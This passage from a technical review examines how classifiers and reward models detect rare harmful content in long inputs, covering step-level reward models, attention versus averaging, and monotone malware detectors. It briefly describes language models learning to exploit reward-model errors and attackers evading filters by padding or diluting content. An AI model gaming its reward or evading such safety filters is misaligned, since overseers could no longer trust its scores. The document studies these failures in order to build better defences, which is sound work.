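They attribute this remaining gap to credit assignment, the task of working out which step was at fault. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so learning that a solution is wrong adds little. If 90% of solutions are wrong, a negative outcome label carries 0.15 bits of information. The position of the first error among 20 steps can add up to 4.3 bits. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found similar accuracy with both kinds of labels on primary-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues suggest that scale explains the difference between the two results, since in their own data a few step labels also did about as well as many outcome labels.

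Labeling the steps of a solution need not take much more human work than labeling the whole solution. Without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake before rejecting a solution, so marking the first mistake and stopping there takes about the same effort. Similarly, a reviewer has to find a harmful passage before flagging a document, and could highlight it. Ten harmful documents of 800 passages each would then provide ten passages known to be harmful, instead of 8,000 passages of which at least ten are harmful.

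The choice of solutions to label also matters. Lightman and colleagues trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to rank 1,000 more for each problem. They then chose mostly high-scoring solutions with wrong final answers for labelling, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. They estimate that this form of active learning uses labels 2.6 times as efficiently as random selection. The estimate compares the slopes of two fitted lines, and the result for the largest actively selected training set fell slightly below its line. When they retrained the selecting model during data collection, training became unstable and the results did not improve. For a safety filter, the equivalent would be to label passages in documents that are known to be harmful but pass the current filter.

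### Product, minimum and length

A reward model that scores steps also needs a rule for combining the scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the individual steps are correct. The product is the probability that all the steps are correct, if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. They also tried using the lowest probability, which corresponds to taking the maximum over harm scores.

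In their experiment, choosing the product or the minimum made little difference. When neutral steps counted as correct, the product gave 78.2% correct answers and the minimum 77.6%. When neutral steps counted as incorrect, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. They note that the product is slightly biased against solutions with many steps, and this bias becomes severe in long answers. In the next table, each sound step scores 0.99 and a flawed step scores 0.10.

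| Answer | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sound steps | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 19 sound steps and a flawed one | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 800 sound steps | 0.0003 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 799 sound steps and a flawed one | 0.00003 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The product ranks the sound answer of 800 steps far below the flawed answer of 20 steps. A language model trained on such scores would learn to write short answers. One flaw among 800 steps barely changes the mean. The minimum looks ideal here only because all sound steps have the same score. If each sound step independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly scoring 0.10 or less, then by the same formula as for false alarms, 2% of sound answers with 20 steps and 55% of those with 800 would contain at least one such step.

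Length also affects which flaws enter the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that if every step has the same error rate, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. At an error rate of 5%, 40% of first errors occur within the first ten steps, and only 0.6% of solutions complete 100 steps without an error. If labelling stops at the first error, the training data will contain very few labelled flaws late in long answers.

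### Step labels without people

Later researchers have looked for cheaper ways to label steps. In one method, a language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of correct final answers is used to estimate whether the solution was still on track. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses eight continuations per step, so a solution of 20 steps takes 160. The method uses this extra computation to turn outcome labels into rough step labels. The estimate depends on the model that writes the continuations, because a strong model may recover from a flawed step and a weak one may fail after a sound step.

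*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how others have extended step scoring to agents. An agent's individual actions are often not clearly right or wrong, so they have to be valued by the eventual outcome. Formal verification tools, which check reasoning mechanically, can also provide labels. Neither approach transfers easily to harmful text, because no program can check whether a passage is harmful, and continuing the document does not reveal it either.

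Some reward models now write out their judgements. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one version that answers only whether the final result is correct, one that gives a verdict on each step, and one that writes an explanation before each verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only outcome labels. It trains a language model to reason about a solution before predicting whether the outcome is correct, and rewards only the prediction. The paper argues that reasoning which judges the steps correctly leads to better predictions, so training reinforces it without step labels. This works only if the validity of the steps determines the outcome and the model cannot predict the outcome without the reasoning. If a classifier could recognise harmful documents by an introduction they share, outcome training would not teach it to examine the other passages.

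Language models can also exploit step scores. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that reward models trained on imperfect step labels have systematic errors, and that a language model trained against them can learn to trigger those errors instead of reasoning better. If an answer's score is the minimum of its step scores, a harmful passage that the reward model misses does not lower the answer's score.

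### One error in a long answer

Until recently, most tests of reward models used answers of at most a few hundred tokens. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on answers that average about 3,000 tokens and run to over 36,000. On most tasks, the model had to prefer one good answer to three worse ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On mathematical reasoning, it had to choose between two answers.

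The best overall score was 74.9%, from a classifier with only 3 billion parameters that outputs a single number per answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which gave their judgements in text, were close behind. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. In reasoning, where one wrong step can invalidate an answer, the best score was 90.2%, from a model that wrote its judgement in text. Most classifiers scored about 70%. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to text-writing models being able to work through the solution before judging it.

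These results do not show whether a model overlooked a particular passage, because the answers differ in many ways. The preferred answers are also longer on average in every category, so a model that favours longer answers has an advantage. Huang and colleagues therefore built a second test, placing a specific factual or safety error at different positions in answers of different lengths. Accuracy depended on the error's position for both kinds of model. Answer length strongly affected the accuracy of models that write their judgement, but had much less effect on classifiers. In a further experiment with training answers of different lengths, the classifiers again generalised better to lengths they had not been trained on.

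The dependence on position means that these reward models have not fully learned that an error counts equally wherever it occurs. More labelled examples with errors in varied positions might correct this, but the experiment does not show how many are needed. Lightman and colleagues varied the number of labelled solutions but not the position of the error. None of the studies here varies both the position of a rare flaw and the number of labels, so it is unknown whether the number of labels a reward model needs grows with the logarithm of the answer's length, as in Sabato and Tishby's bound, or much faster.

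## Attention against averaging when few tokens carry the signal

Barnfield and colleagues compare attention and averaging classifiers on inputs where only a few tokens carry the signal. They calculate how strong the signal must be for each kind of classifier to detect it, and how well a small attention layer learns to detect it from labelled examples.

### Harmless inputs that contain no signal

In their model, each of an input's L tokens is a vector of d numbers with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. A share π of inputs are positive. In these, R of the tokens also contain the signal θξ, where ξ is a fixed vector of length 1 and θ is the signal strength. These R tokens can be anywhere, as long as the signal does not favour a few particular positions.

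When d is 1,000, adding a signal of strength 6 hardly changes a token's length, because the noise alone has a length of about 32. But in any single direction the noise has a standard deviation of only 1. A detector given ξ can compute each token's projection ξ·x, which is about 6 for a token with the signal and about 0 for the others.

The classifier must decide whether there is any signal, which the task of Lahoti and colleagues does not require. This decision needs a cut-off, and the best cut-off depends on the prevalence π.

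Barnfield and colleagues compare three classifiers, each of which flags an input if its score is positive:

| Classifier | Score for tokens x(1), …, x(L) | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened linear | w(1)·x(1) + … + w(L)·x(L) + b | Ld + 1 |
| Mean-pooled linear | w·[x(1) + … + x(L)]/L + b | d + 1 |
| Single-layer attention | w·[a(1)x(1) + … + a(L)x(L)] + b | 2d + 1 |

The attention weights a(k) come from a softmax, so they are proportional to exp(q·x(k)) and add up to one. The learned vector q is called the query. If q is zero, the attention classifier becomes the mean-pooled one.

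### How averaging dilutes the signal

The best weight vector for the mean-pooled classifier points along ξ, so only projections onto ξ matter.

1. The R signal tokens add θR to the sum of the projections. Dividing by L leaves a signal of θR/L in the mean.
2. The noise in the L projections is independent, so its sum has a standard deviation of √L. Dividing by L leaves 1/√L.
3. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore (θR/L)/(1/√L) = θR/√L.

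Averaging also reduces the noise, but more slowly than it reduces the signal. If half of the inputs are positive, the lowest possible error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds half the signal-to-noise ratio. An error of 1% requires a ratio of 4.65. The table shows the results for a single signal token (R = 1).

| Tokens L | Signal in the mean at θ = 6 | Noise in the mean | Lowest error at θ = 6 | θ needed for 1% error |
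|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 38% | 47 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.01 | 49% | 465 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000006 | 0.001 | 49.9% | 4,650 |

The flattened classifier has separate weights for each position, but these help little when the signal can be anywhere, because extra weight on one position helps only if the signal is there. With balanced classes and uniformly random positions, its lowest error equals that of the mean-pooled classifier. More generally, as L grows, the lowest error of both classifiers goes to zero if θR/√L grows without limit. If θR/√L goes to zero, their lowest error goes to min(π, 1 − π), the error from always predicting the more common label.

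A moderate ratio is less useful when positives are rare. At a ratio of 3 and balanced classes, the cut-off that minimises total errors misses 6.7% of positives. If only 1% of inputs are positive, the error-minimising cut-off is higher and misses 51% of them. A developer who cares more about missed attacks than about false alarms would have to choose a lower cut-off.

Averaging works well when the signal is spread across many tokens. If each word of the 32,000-word document is a token, the ratio for a forty-word request is 0.22θ, so an error of 1% requires a θ of about 21. If the signal were a hostile tone in 4,000 of the words, a θ of 0.21 would be enough. At that θ, no single word would stand out from the noise, so a detector that relied on the highest-scoring word would do badly.

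### What attention can represent

A much weaker signal is enough for attention. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the lowest error of the attention classifier goes to zero as L grows, if R stays constant and θ/√(2 ln L) stays above a fixed number greater than 1.

In the proof, q and w both point along ξ, and q is extremely long. The softmax then puts almost all its weight on the token with the largest projection, so attention acts as a maximum. In a negative input, the largest of the L standard normal projections is about √(2 ln L). In a positive input, the signal token's projection is about θ. If θ is larger than √(2 ln L) by a constant factor, the gap between the two grows with L, and a cut-off halfway between them separates the classes.

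The next table gives the results of this strategy at finite lengths, again with R = 1 and balanced classes.

| Tokens L | √(2 ln L) | Error at θ = 6 | θ needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.0% | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 4.9% | 7.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 14% | 7.9 |

When the input becomes 10,000 times longer, the mean needs a signal 100 times as strong, while the maximum needs one only about a third stronger. The error still rises with length if the signal stays the same. At a million tokens, θ = 6 is above √(2 ln L), but one input in seven is still misclassified because the theorem applies only in the limit of infinite length. The condition is also only sufficient, so it does not show that attention fails on weaker signals.

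This result depends on the softmax. Suppose each token's weight is instead a fixed function of its own projection, such as the sigmoid, that rises continuously from 0 to 1 and is positive at zero. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the classifier's error again tends to min(π, 1 − π) as θR/√L goes to zero. About half of the noise tokens have positive projections onto q and keep a substantial weight, so their combined noise still grows as √L. The signal tokens cannot compensate because their weights are at most 1. Softmax weights, by contrast, add up to one, so a very high projection for one token reduces the weights of all the others.

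A network can suppress noise without competition between tokens. The soft threshold in the networks of Lahoti and colleagues also treats each response separately, but it sets small responses to exactly zero, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. If the threshold rises slightly faster than √(2 ln L), it removes nearly all the noise.

### How two gradient steps find the signal

Those results assume the best possible weights, but a learner has to find them from data. To analyse learning, Barnfield and colleagues keep L, R, θ and π constant while the dimension d and the number of examples n grow in proportion. They split the training data into two parts and study the following procedure.

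1. All weights start at zero, so attention starts as a plain mean. One gradient step on the first part of the data moves w towards the average of y times the mean token, where y is the label, +1 or −1. Positive inputs contribute signal and noise to this average, and negative inputs contribute only noise.
2. The query does not move in the first step, because the output does not depend on attention while w is zero. In a second step on the same data, a positive input moves q so that tokens with above-average scores under w get more weight. Since w now points partly along ξ, these tend to be the signal tokens, and q moves towards ξ.
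3. With q frozen, ordinary training on the second part of the data finds the best w and b.

After the first step, the cosine of the angle between w and ξ is

1/√(1 + L·d/(n·(πθR)²))

where n counts only the first part of the data. A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. For L = 10, R = 3, θ = 6, π = 0.2 and d = n = 1,000, it is 0.75. If the inputs are 100 times longer, it falls to 0.11. It also falls to 0.11 if the prevalence drops from 20% to 2%. In both cases, getting back to 0.75 takes 100 times as many examples.

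The number of examples needed for a given alignment is thus proportional to L/π². One factor of 1/π comes from having fewer examples that contain the signal, and the other from the noise that the negatives add to the average. If the loss gave both classes the same total weight, most of the noise would come from the few positives, and the number of examples needed would grow only as L/π.

With more examples, q also aligns with ξ, and the remaining gap to perfect alignment shrinks as 1/n. However, q can end up pointing in the opposite direction. On a negative input, the second step lowers the score by moving attention away from tokens that score highly under w. When negatives are far more common than positives, their combined effect on q can outweigh that of the positives. Barnfield and colleagues show that a large first step for the bias b prevents this under the logistic loss when π is below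 one half. The bias becomes strongly negative, so the network already classifies the negatives correctly and they have little effect on the second step.

### Test error and capacity

For the final stage of training, Barnfield and colleagues derive exact formulas for the test error in the limit of large d. With a squared loss and a vanishing penalty on the weights, these formulas simplify when n, now the number of examples in the second part, is large compared with d:

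- attention: E(A) + C(A)·d/n
- mean-pooled: E(L) + C(L)·d/n
- flattened: E(L) + L·C(L)·d/n

E(A) and E(L) are the errors that remain with unlimited data, and C(A) and C(L) are constants that do not depend on n. The two linear classifiers approach the same error, but the flattened one needs L times as many examples to get equally close. Averaging applies the same weights at every position, so this is another case of the k-fold saving from weight sharing. The saving does not overcome dilution, and both linear classifiers still have an error of 21% with unlimited data when L = 10, R = 1, θ = 5 and the classes are balanced. In simulations of this case with d = 1,000, the attention classifier did better than both.

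Attention can do worse, with E(A) higher than E(L), if too few examples or poorly chosen step sizes leave q badly aligned with ξ. Attention then puts more weight on tokens without the signal, and the classifier also loses some of the noise reduction from averaging over all tokens. More data in the final stage cannot fix this because q is frozen.

Prevalence affects the trained classifiers too. When the ratio θR/√L is 3 and the prevalence is 1%, training the linear classifiers with the squared loss on unlimited data puts their cut-off 18 noise standard deviations above the average negative input. The average positive is only 3 standard deviations above the average negative, so the classifiers flag practically nothing. A developer can fix this by choosing a new cut-off after training, because the weights still point in the right direction.

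Barnfield and colleagues also study capacity, the largest number of training examples that a classifier can typically separate without error. They present their capacity formulas as a conjecture because the derivation is partly heuristic. The flattened classifier has L times the capacity of the mean-pooled one because it has more weights, but this does not make it better on new inputs. In a test with two tokens and a well-aligned query, the capacity of attention was between those of the other two classifiers.

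Low prevalence makes training data easier to separate even when there is nothing to learn. With no signal, the conjectured capacity of the mean-pooled classifier is 2d examples when the classes are balanced and about 19d when prevalence is 1%. With d = 1,000, the classifier could perfectly separate 190 positives from 18,810 negatives that differ only in random noise. A perfect fit to a training set with few harmful examples is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found a real pattern.

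### When every input has a relevant token

*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) theoretically analyzes a related problem in which every input contains a relevant token and the learner has to predict a number from it. A hidden direction, k*, marks the relevant token, and the projection of that token onto a second hidden direction, v*, gives the label apart from noise. In the paper's language example, a text consists of a question and an answer, and the task is to judge the sentiment of the answer alone. Here k* picks out a sentiment word in the answer, and v* separates positive from negative words.

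A linear predictor on the whole input does no better here than always predicting zero. Marion and colleagues prove that a simplified attention layer asymptotically reaches the lowest possible error, and that gradient descent can find both directions. Their layer weights each token separately, without a softmax, which works because their signal is much stronger, with a length of √(d/2), or about 22 for d = 1,000. They analyze training on the true expected error instead of the error on a finite training set, so they do not establish how many examples are needed.

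Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, explain why the softmax suits this task. If the signal shifts the relevant token along k*, Bayes' rule gives the probability that token k is the relevant one as

exp(c·k*·x(k)) / [exp(c·k*·x(1)) + … + exp(c·k*·x(L))]

where c depends on the signal strength. These are exactly the softmax weights for the query c·k*. The best prediction is the average of the tokens' projections onto v*, weighted by these probabilities, and a single attention layer can compute it. Linear attention, which replaces the exponential with a straight line and does not normalise the weights, cannot reach this error. With a finite number of examples proportional to the dimension, softmax attention is no longer optimal, but Duranthon and colleagues find that it consistently does better than linear attention.

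This optimality does not extend to detection. When a single signal token may or may not be present, with all positions equally likely, the best test averages exp(θξ·x(k)) over all tokens and compares the result with a cut-off. Apart from the factor 1/L, this average is the denominator of a softmax with the query θξ. Softmax attention divides by that denominator, which removes some of the evidence about whether the input contains a signal.

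*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) compares how many examples different architectures need. In its task, each output depends on q of the N tokens, where q is now a number, not the query. The input lists the positions of these tokens, and these positions vary from one input to the next.

| Architecture | Same q tokens for all outputs | Different tokens for each output |
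|---|---|---|
| Transformer with one layer and q attention heads | almost independent of N | almost independent of N |
| Recurrent network | almost independent of N | at least a power of N |
| Network with a fully connected first layer | at least order N·d | at least order N·d |

A transformer with fewer than q attention heads (sets of attention weights) cannot learn the general task even from unlimited data. A recurrent network has limited memory. If all outputs need the same few tokens, it can store just those, but if every output needs a different token, it has to store almost the whole input.

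For the fully connected network, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the error is at least 1 − n/(Nd) in the simplest case, where a constant prediction has an error of 1. With N = 800 tokens of d = 40 numbers each, training on n = 3,200 examples leaves an error of at least 0.9. This is because a penalty on squared weights keeps each first-layer weight vector within the span of the training inputs, which covers at most n of the Nd dimensions, while the label can depend on any of them. The bound holds for networks of any width and for any later layers, including attention.

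The result for transformers assumes a learner that finds the best fit to the training data with weights of limited size, which gradient descent may not do. In experiments with an adaptive optimiser, the number of training examples the transformer needed still grew much more slowly with N than the number the fully connected network needed. A greater difference from safety detection is that the input includes the location of the relevant tokens, whereas a filter has to recognise the harmful passage by its content. The theorem therefore does not give the number of labelled documents a filter would need.

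### Longer inputs and less convenient noise

The proof that attention can detect weak signals lets the norm of the query q grow without limit at each input length, but a trained classifier has a fixed query. Every additional token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, so the signal token's weight shrinks. The table gives the approximate weight of one signal token at θ = 6, for queries that point exactly along ξ.

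| Tokens L | Query of length 1 | Query of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 42% |

A query that works on short training documents can therefore fail on much longer ones. Barnfield and colleagues do not analyse this case, because their learning results assume the same fixed L in training and testing. A query with a larger norm delays the dilution, but it also makes attention behave more like a maximum, which raises more false alarms as documents get longer. Researchers have measured attention dilution in guardrail models, and attention probes for Gemini have missed attacks in long contexts.

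Gaussian noise also favours attention. Very high projections are rare in a normal distribution, so the required signal grows only as the square root of a logarithm. Real harmless text can resemble the target much more closely than Gaussian noise does. If a security manual contains 50 harmless passages that match the query as well as the one harmful passage does, the softmax gives the harmful passage about 2% of the weight, whatever the norm of the query vector.

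The model also has only one signal direction, whereas a safety filter has to detect many kinds of harm. A single query would have to match all of them, and a direction that partly matches several kinds may also match harmless text. More attention heads could each specialise in one kind, but each head would need its own harmful training examples.

The tokens in the model are independent, and a single layer reads them directly. In a language model, earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens. They may copy traces of a harmful request into the vectors of many later words, which would raise R and make averaging more effective. They may also blend the request with the surrounding harmless text, which would lower θ.

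## Experiments on small objects in images, malicious program files and toxic comments

In three experiments published between 2017 and 2021, researchers trained networks to find a small digit in a large image, malicious code in a program file and toxic language in a comment. Only the image experiment measured sample efficiency directly, using six training-set sizes. The malware researchers used two sizes, and the researchers who studied comments reported only final accuracy at one size per task. None of the experiments compared a CNN with an LCN or an FCN on the same inputs, so they do not test the sample-efficiency gains that Lahoti and colleagues proved for a signal that can appear in any patch.

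### A handwritten 3 among other digits

Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019), in *Needles in Haystacks*, trained CNNs to decide whether an image contains a handwritten 3. They placed digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels at random on a blank square canvas 64 to 1,024 pixels wide, so the 3 filled between 19.1% and 0.075% of the image. Positive images contained one 3 and up to 400 other digits. Negative images had another digit in place of the 3, so counting digits would not help. Each canvas size had 11,276 training images, half of them positive, and the labels did not indicate where the 3 was.

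The best networks were reasonably accurate when the 3 filled more than 0.3% of the image. At smaller shares, accuracy was poor or no better than chance. The forty-word request makes up 0.125% of the 32,000-word document, a share between the two smallest tested.

Some of this decline would occur even in a network that recognises digits fairly well. An example is a network that has a 1% chance of mistaking each other digit for a 3, independently, and flags any image in which it detects a 3.

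| Canvas side, in pixels | Share filled by the 3 | Digits in a negative image | Negative images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19.1% | 3 | 3% |
| 128 | 4.8% | 6 | 6% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 26 | 23% |
| 512 | 0.3% | 101 | 64% |
| 1,024 | 0.075% | 401 | 98% |

To flag fewer than 10% of negative images on the largest canvas, the network could mistake at most about one digit in 3,800 for a 3. It therefore has to learn the shape of a 3 much more precisely from the same number of examples.

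### How many images the networks needed

Pawlowski and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 1,400 to 22,552. More images improved accuracy, especially when the object filled a small share of the image, and the number needed to reach 70% or 85% accuracy rose rapidly as that share fell. They did not fit a formula to this growth. It would be hard to tell whether the growth was linear or faster, because the largest training set was only 16 times the size of the smallest, while the canvas area grew 256-fold.

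The largest training set also reused the same handwritten 3s. Its additional images contained new positions and surrounding digits but few new examples of the target, so they resembled augmented data more than newly collected data.

Sabato and Tishby's bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of instances, but it assumes a learner that finds the best-fitting rule. Most of the network designs tested here failed to memorise a training set of 11,276 images when the object filled a small share of each image, although all of them could memorise an equally large set of pure Gaussian noise. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest that clutter made of real digits is harder for a CNN than Gaussian noise. If so, theorems that assume Gaussian noise may be too optimistic about real inputs.

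In a further test, they kept the total at about 11,000 images and the share at 1.2%, but varied the proportion of training images that contained a 3 from 1% to 99%. Accuracy fell as the classes became more unequal, even though they showed the rarer class more often to compensate. At 1%, the network had only about 113 training images with a 3, which is closer to the position of a developer with few harmful examples.

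### Field of view, pooling and size

The networks scored many regions of the image and then pooled the scores. Pawlowski and colleagues varied the size of the receptive field, the region each score could depend on. Receptive fields 33 or 177 pixels wide clearly outperformed a 9-pixel one, which is too small to cover a whole digit.

The experiments compared four pooling rules, namely the mean, the maximum, a smooth approximation of the maximum and an attention-weighted mean. All four performed about equally well when the pattern filled a large share of the input. When the share was small, the maximum was the most accurate and the quickest to fit the training data, which fits Barnfield and colleagues' later analysis of dilution. Attention could approximate a maximum, but it would have to learn to do so from the same scarce examples. The maximum and its smooth approximation also performed best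 when the classes were unequal in size.

Networks with more filters were more accurate, especially at small shares, although one would expect the opposite from their number of weights. The advantage disappeared with only about 3,000 training images.

### Tumours on pathology slides

For a more realistic test, Pawlowski and colleagues used microscope images of tissue, labelled by whether they contained breast cancer metastases. They took crops 128 to 512 pixels wide in which the tumour filled 0.1% to 100% of the area. The networks did reasonably well when the tumour filled more than 1% of the crop and poorly below that. In complete slides, cancer cells can fill as little as 0.000001% of the image.

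Two of the design results were reversed. The 9-pixel receptive field was best, probably because the texture of the tissue mattered more than the shape of the tumour. At the smallest shares, the mean and attention did better than the maximum. A tumour filling 0.5% of a 512-pixel crop covers about 1,300 pixels, while a 9-pixel-wide receptive field covers 81, so the evidence is spread over many positions, which may have favoured averaging.

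These reversals are weak evidence because the datasets contained few tumours. Depending on the crop size and share, the training sets contained 20 to 235 distinct lesions and the test sets 5 to 18. Pawlowski and colleagues took up to 50 random crops around each lesion, so one training set had 8,312 positive images of only 173 lesions.

### A maximum over a whole program file

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) applies a CNN called MalConv to Windows program files of up to about two million bytes. Each file has a single label, malicious or harmless.

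1. It replaces each byte with a vector of eight learned numbers. The raw value of a byte would be misleading, because bytes with similar values need not have similar meanings.
2. It applies 128 filters to each block of 500 bytes. A file of two million bytes has 4,000 blocks, and every filter gives each block a score.
3. For each filter, it keeps only the highest score in the file. This leaves 128 numbers, whatever the file's length.
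4. A small fully connected network turns these numbers into a probability that the file is malicious.

The basic filter has 500 × 8 = 4,000 weights, and MalConv applies the same weights to every block. A fully connected unit for the whole file would need 16 million weights.

The maximum suits this task because most parts of a Windows program can appear in almost any order if the addresses that point to them are updated, so the same malicious code can be near the start of one file and near the end of another. This code may also occur only once, in which case a mean would dilute it. The maximum worked better than the mean in Raff and colleagues' tests.

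MalConv is not fully invariant to position because its blocks do not overlap. A piece of code can straddle a boundary, as with the forty-word patches, and the filters have to learn from data to recognise it at different alignments.

Raff and colleagues also trained models on random chunks of 500 to 10,000 bytes, each with the label of its file. These models reached up to 95% accuracy in training but often only 65% to 80% on new files. Much of a malicious program is ordinary code, so many of the chunks labelled malicious were harmless. Blum and Kalai's method has the same kind of label noise, but it relies on the parts of each input being independent, and the parts of a program depend on each other.

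### MalConv against other detectors

An antivirus company supplied 400,000 training files, half of them malicious, and later a larger set of about two million. Raff and colleagues tested on 77,349 other files from the company and on 65,821 files from public sources. The public files are the harder test of generalisation, because they come from a different source than the training data.

They compared MalConv with two other detectors. One checks for exact short sequences of bytes, called byte n-grams. The other reads only about 300 bytes of the file's header, which describes the program's layout. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on malicious and harmless files.

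| Detector | 400,000 training files: public test | 400,000: company test | 2 million training files: public test | 2 million: company test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 88.1% | 89.6% | 94.0% | 90.9% |
| Byte n-grams | 87.0% | 92.5% | 82.6% | 91.6% |
| Header network | 90.8% | 83.7% | not given | not given |

When trained on five times as many files, MalConv improved on both tests and the n-gram detector got worse on both. But two training-set sizes are too few to estimate how many labels either detector needs. MalConv's gain of 5.9 points on the public test is also a misleading measure of learning, because its AUC there fell slightly, from 98.5% to 98.1%. It ranked the files no better, so the gain must have come from a better-placed cut-off. On the company test, its AUC rose from 95.8% to 98.2%.

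MalConv relied mostly on file headers, rather than on malicious code at arbitrary offsets. Raff and colleagues traced its decisions on 224 files to the blocks with the highest scores. About 60% of the blocks that counted as evidence of malice were in the header, and about 11% were in the main section for executable code. Earlier n-gram detectors had taken almost all their evidence from the header.

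The length limit was needed because memory use grew with file length, and some Windows programs exceed 100 million bytes. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, removed the limit by changing how the maximum is computed so that memory use stays constant as files get longer. The change also cut memory use by a factor of 116 and made training up to 25.8 times faster.

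### Scores that added content cannot lower

Taking a maximum preserves evidence of malice, but added harmless content can still make MalConv miss a malicious file. Some of its filters respond to code typical of harmless programs, and the final layers can give these filters negative weights. An attacker can therefore lower a file's malware score by appending harmless-looking bytes that the program never uses. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) did this to 1,000 malicious files in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, and 95.4% of them evaded MalConv.

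They then retrained MalConv with no negative weights. In simplified form, its final score is

S = w(1)·m(1) + … + w(128)·m(128) + b

where m(i) is the highest score of filter i and every weight w(i) is zero or positive. Adding blocks to a file leaves the scores of the existing blocks unchanged, so each m(i) can only stay the same or rise, and so can S. A classifier with this property is called monotone. Harmless training files still influence the constant b, which sets how much evidence of malice is needed for a flag.

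Only 0.6% of the files evaded the new version, and they did so because of padding. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special value. Malicious training files were shorter on average, so the model had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Appending bytes replaced some of the padding and so lowered the score. Fleshman and colleagues point out that fixing the padding's vector at zero would prevent this.

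Neither a mean nor an attention-weighted mean is monotone, because added content can dilute the harmful part. A maximum over a language model's tokens is monotone only under some additions. In a model with a causal mask, text added after a harmful request cannot change the activations at the request, but text added before it can.

### What monotone detectors give up

A monotone detector cannot use harmless content as evidence that an input is safe. The table shows how much this limitation reduced performance when there was no attack. The spam filters used the 10,000 most common words in two email collections.

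| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Recall, ordinary | Recall, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| Byte n-grams | 95.5% | 91.1% | 98.7% | 88.5% |
| Spam, 2006 | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| Spam, 2007 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 99.9% | 94.0% |

MalConv's false negative rate rose from 2.8% to 11.2%. But when Fleshman and colleagues added the most harmless-looking words to spam, seven words were enough to get every message past the ordinary 2006 filter, and four were enough for the 2007 filter. Added words could not lower a message's score from the non-negative filters.

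*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that an earlier monotone malware classifier by Incer and colleagues lost 13% of its detection rate on later files. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues applied monotonicity to logs of what a program does while it runs. Each new log line can raise the predicted probability of malware but never lower it, so later activity cannot cancel an alarm raised during execution.

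Monotonicity protects a detector only if the attacker cannot lower its inputs. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) tested this with eight attacks on Windows malware. When the inputs were 40 hand-picked numbers that are hard to reduce, such as the number of sections in a file, no attack fooled the monotone network. But its AUC was only 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network that also resisted every attack.

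They then used a standard set of several thousand features, which includes the share of the file made up by each byte value. An attacker can lower such a share by adding other bytes, which is another form of dilution. With these features, the monotone network still detected 71.5% of malicious files after all the attacks, and the ordinary network detected 82.0%. Gimenez and colleagues raised this to 96.0%, with an AUC of 93.0%, by learning from examples of attacks which combinations of features those attacks cannot lower.

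They also prove that any detector whose "malicious" verdict stays the same under all permitted changes is equivalent to a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. The proof builds the transformation from the robust detector's ranking of programs, so it does not help a developer who does not already have such a detector.

A recent detector may have removed much of the loss in accuracy. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) treats an Android app as a set of strings, such as the permissions it requests. A text encoder and a small network turn each string into a vector. The detector then takes the maximum of each coordinate over all strings and adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. Unlike Fleshman and colleagues, who constrained every layer, Herzog and colleagues constrain only the part after the maximum, which is enough for monotonicity.

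The text encoder also lets the detector use strings that did not exist during training. In the test period, 85% of the distinct strings were absent from the training year, and earlier monotone detectors ignored them. Herzog and colleagues report that none of five kinds of attack, with up to 100 pieces of harmless code added per app, evaded their detector, and that its accuracy on unmodified apps matches that of the best existing detectors.

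Better features cannot prevent errors when malicious inputs differ from harmless ones only in what they lack. Herzog and colleagues note that a monotone detector must then flag both or neither. For example, a monotone text filter that flags the extortion demand on its own must also flag every news report that quotes it. The guarantee also covers only additions, so an attacker may still evade detection by rewriting the request.

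### Convolutions and transformers on toxic comments

By 2021, transformers were the standard design for pretrained language models. In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) asked how much of their success was due to pretraining rather than to self-attention. They replaced self-attention with convolutions in a model of about 230 million parameters. They pretrained both versions to fill in missing words in web text, then trained them on labelled examples for each task. They also trained both versions without pretraining.

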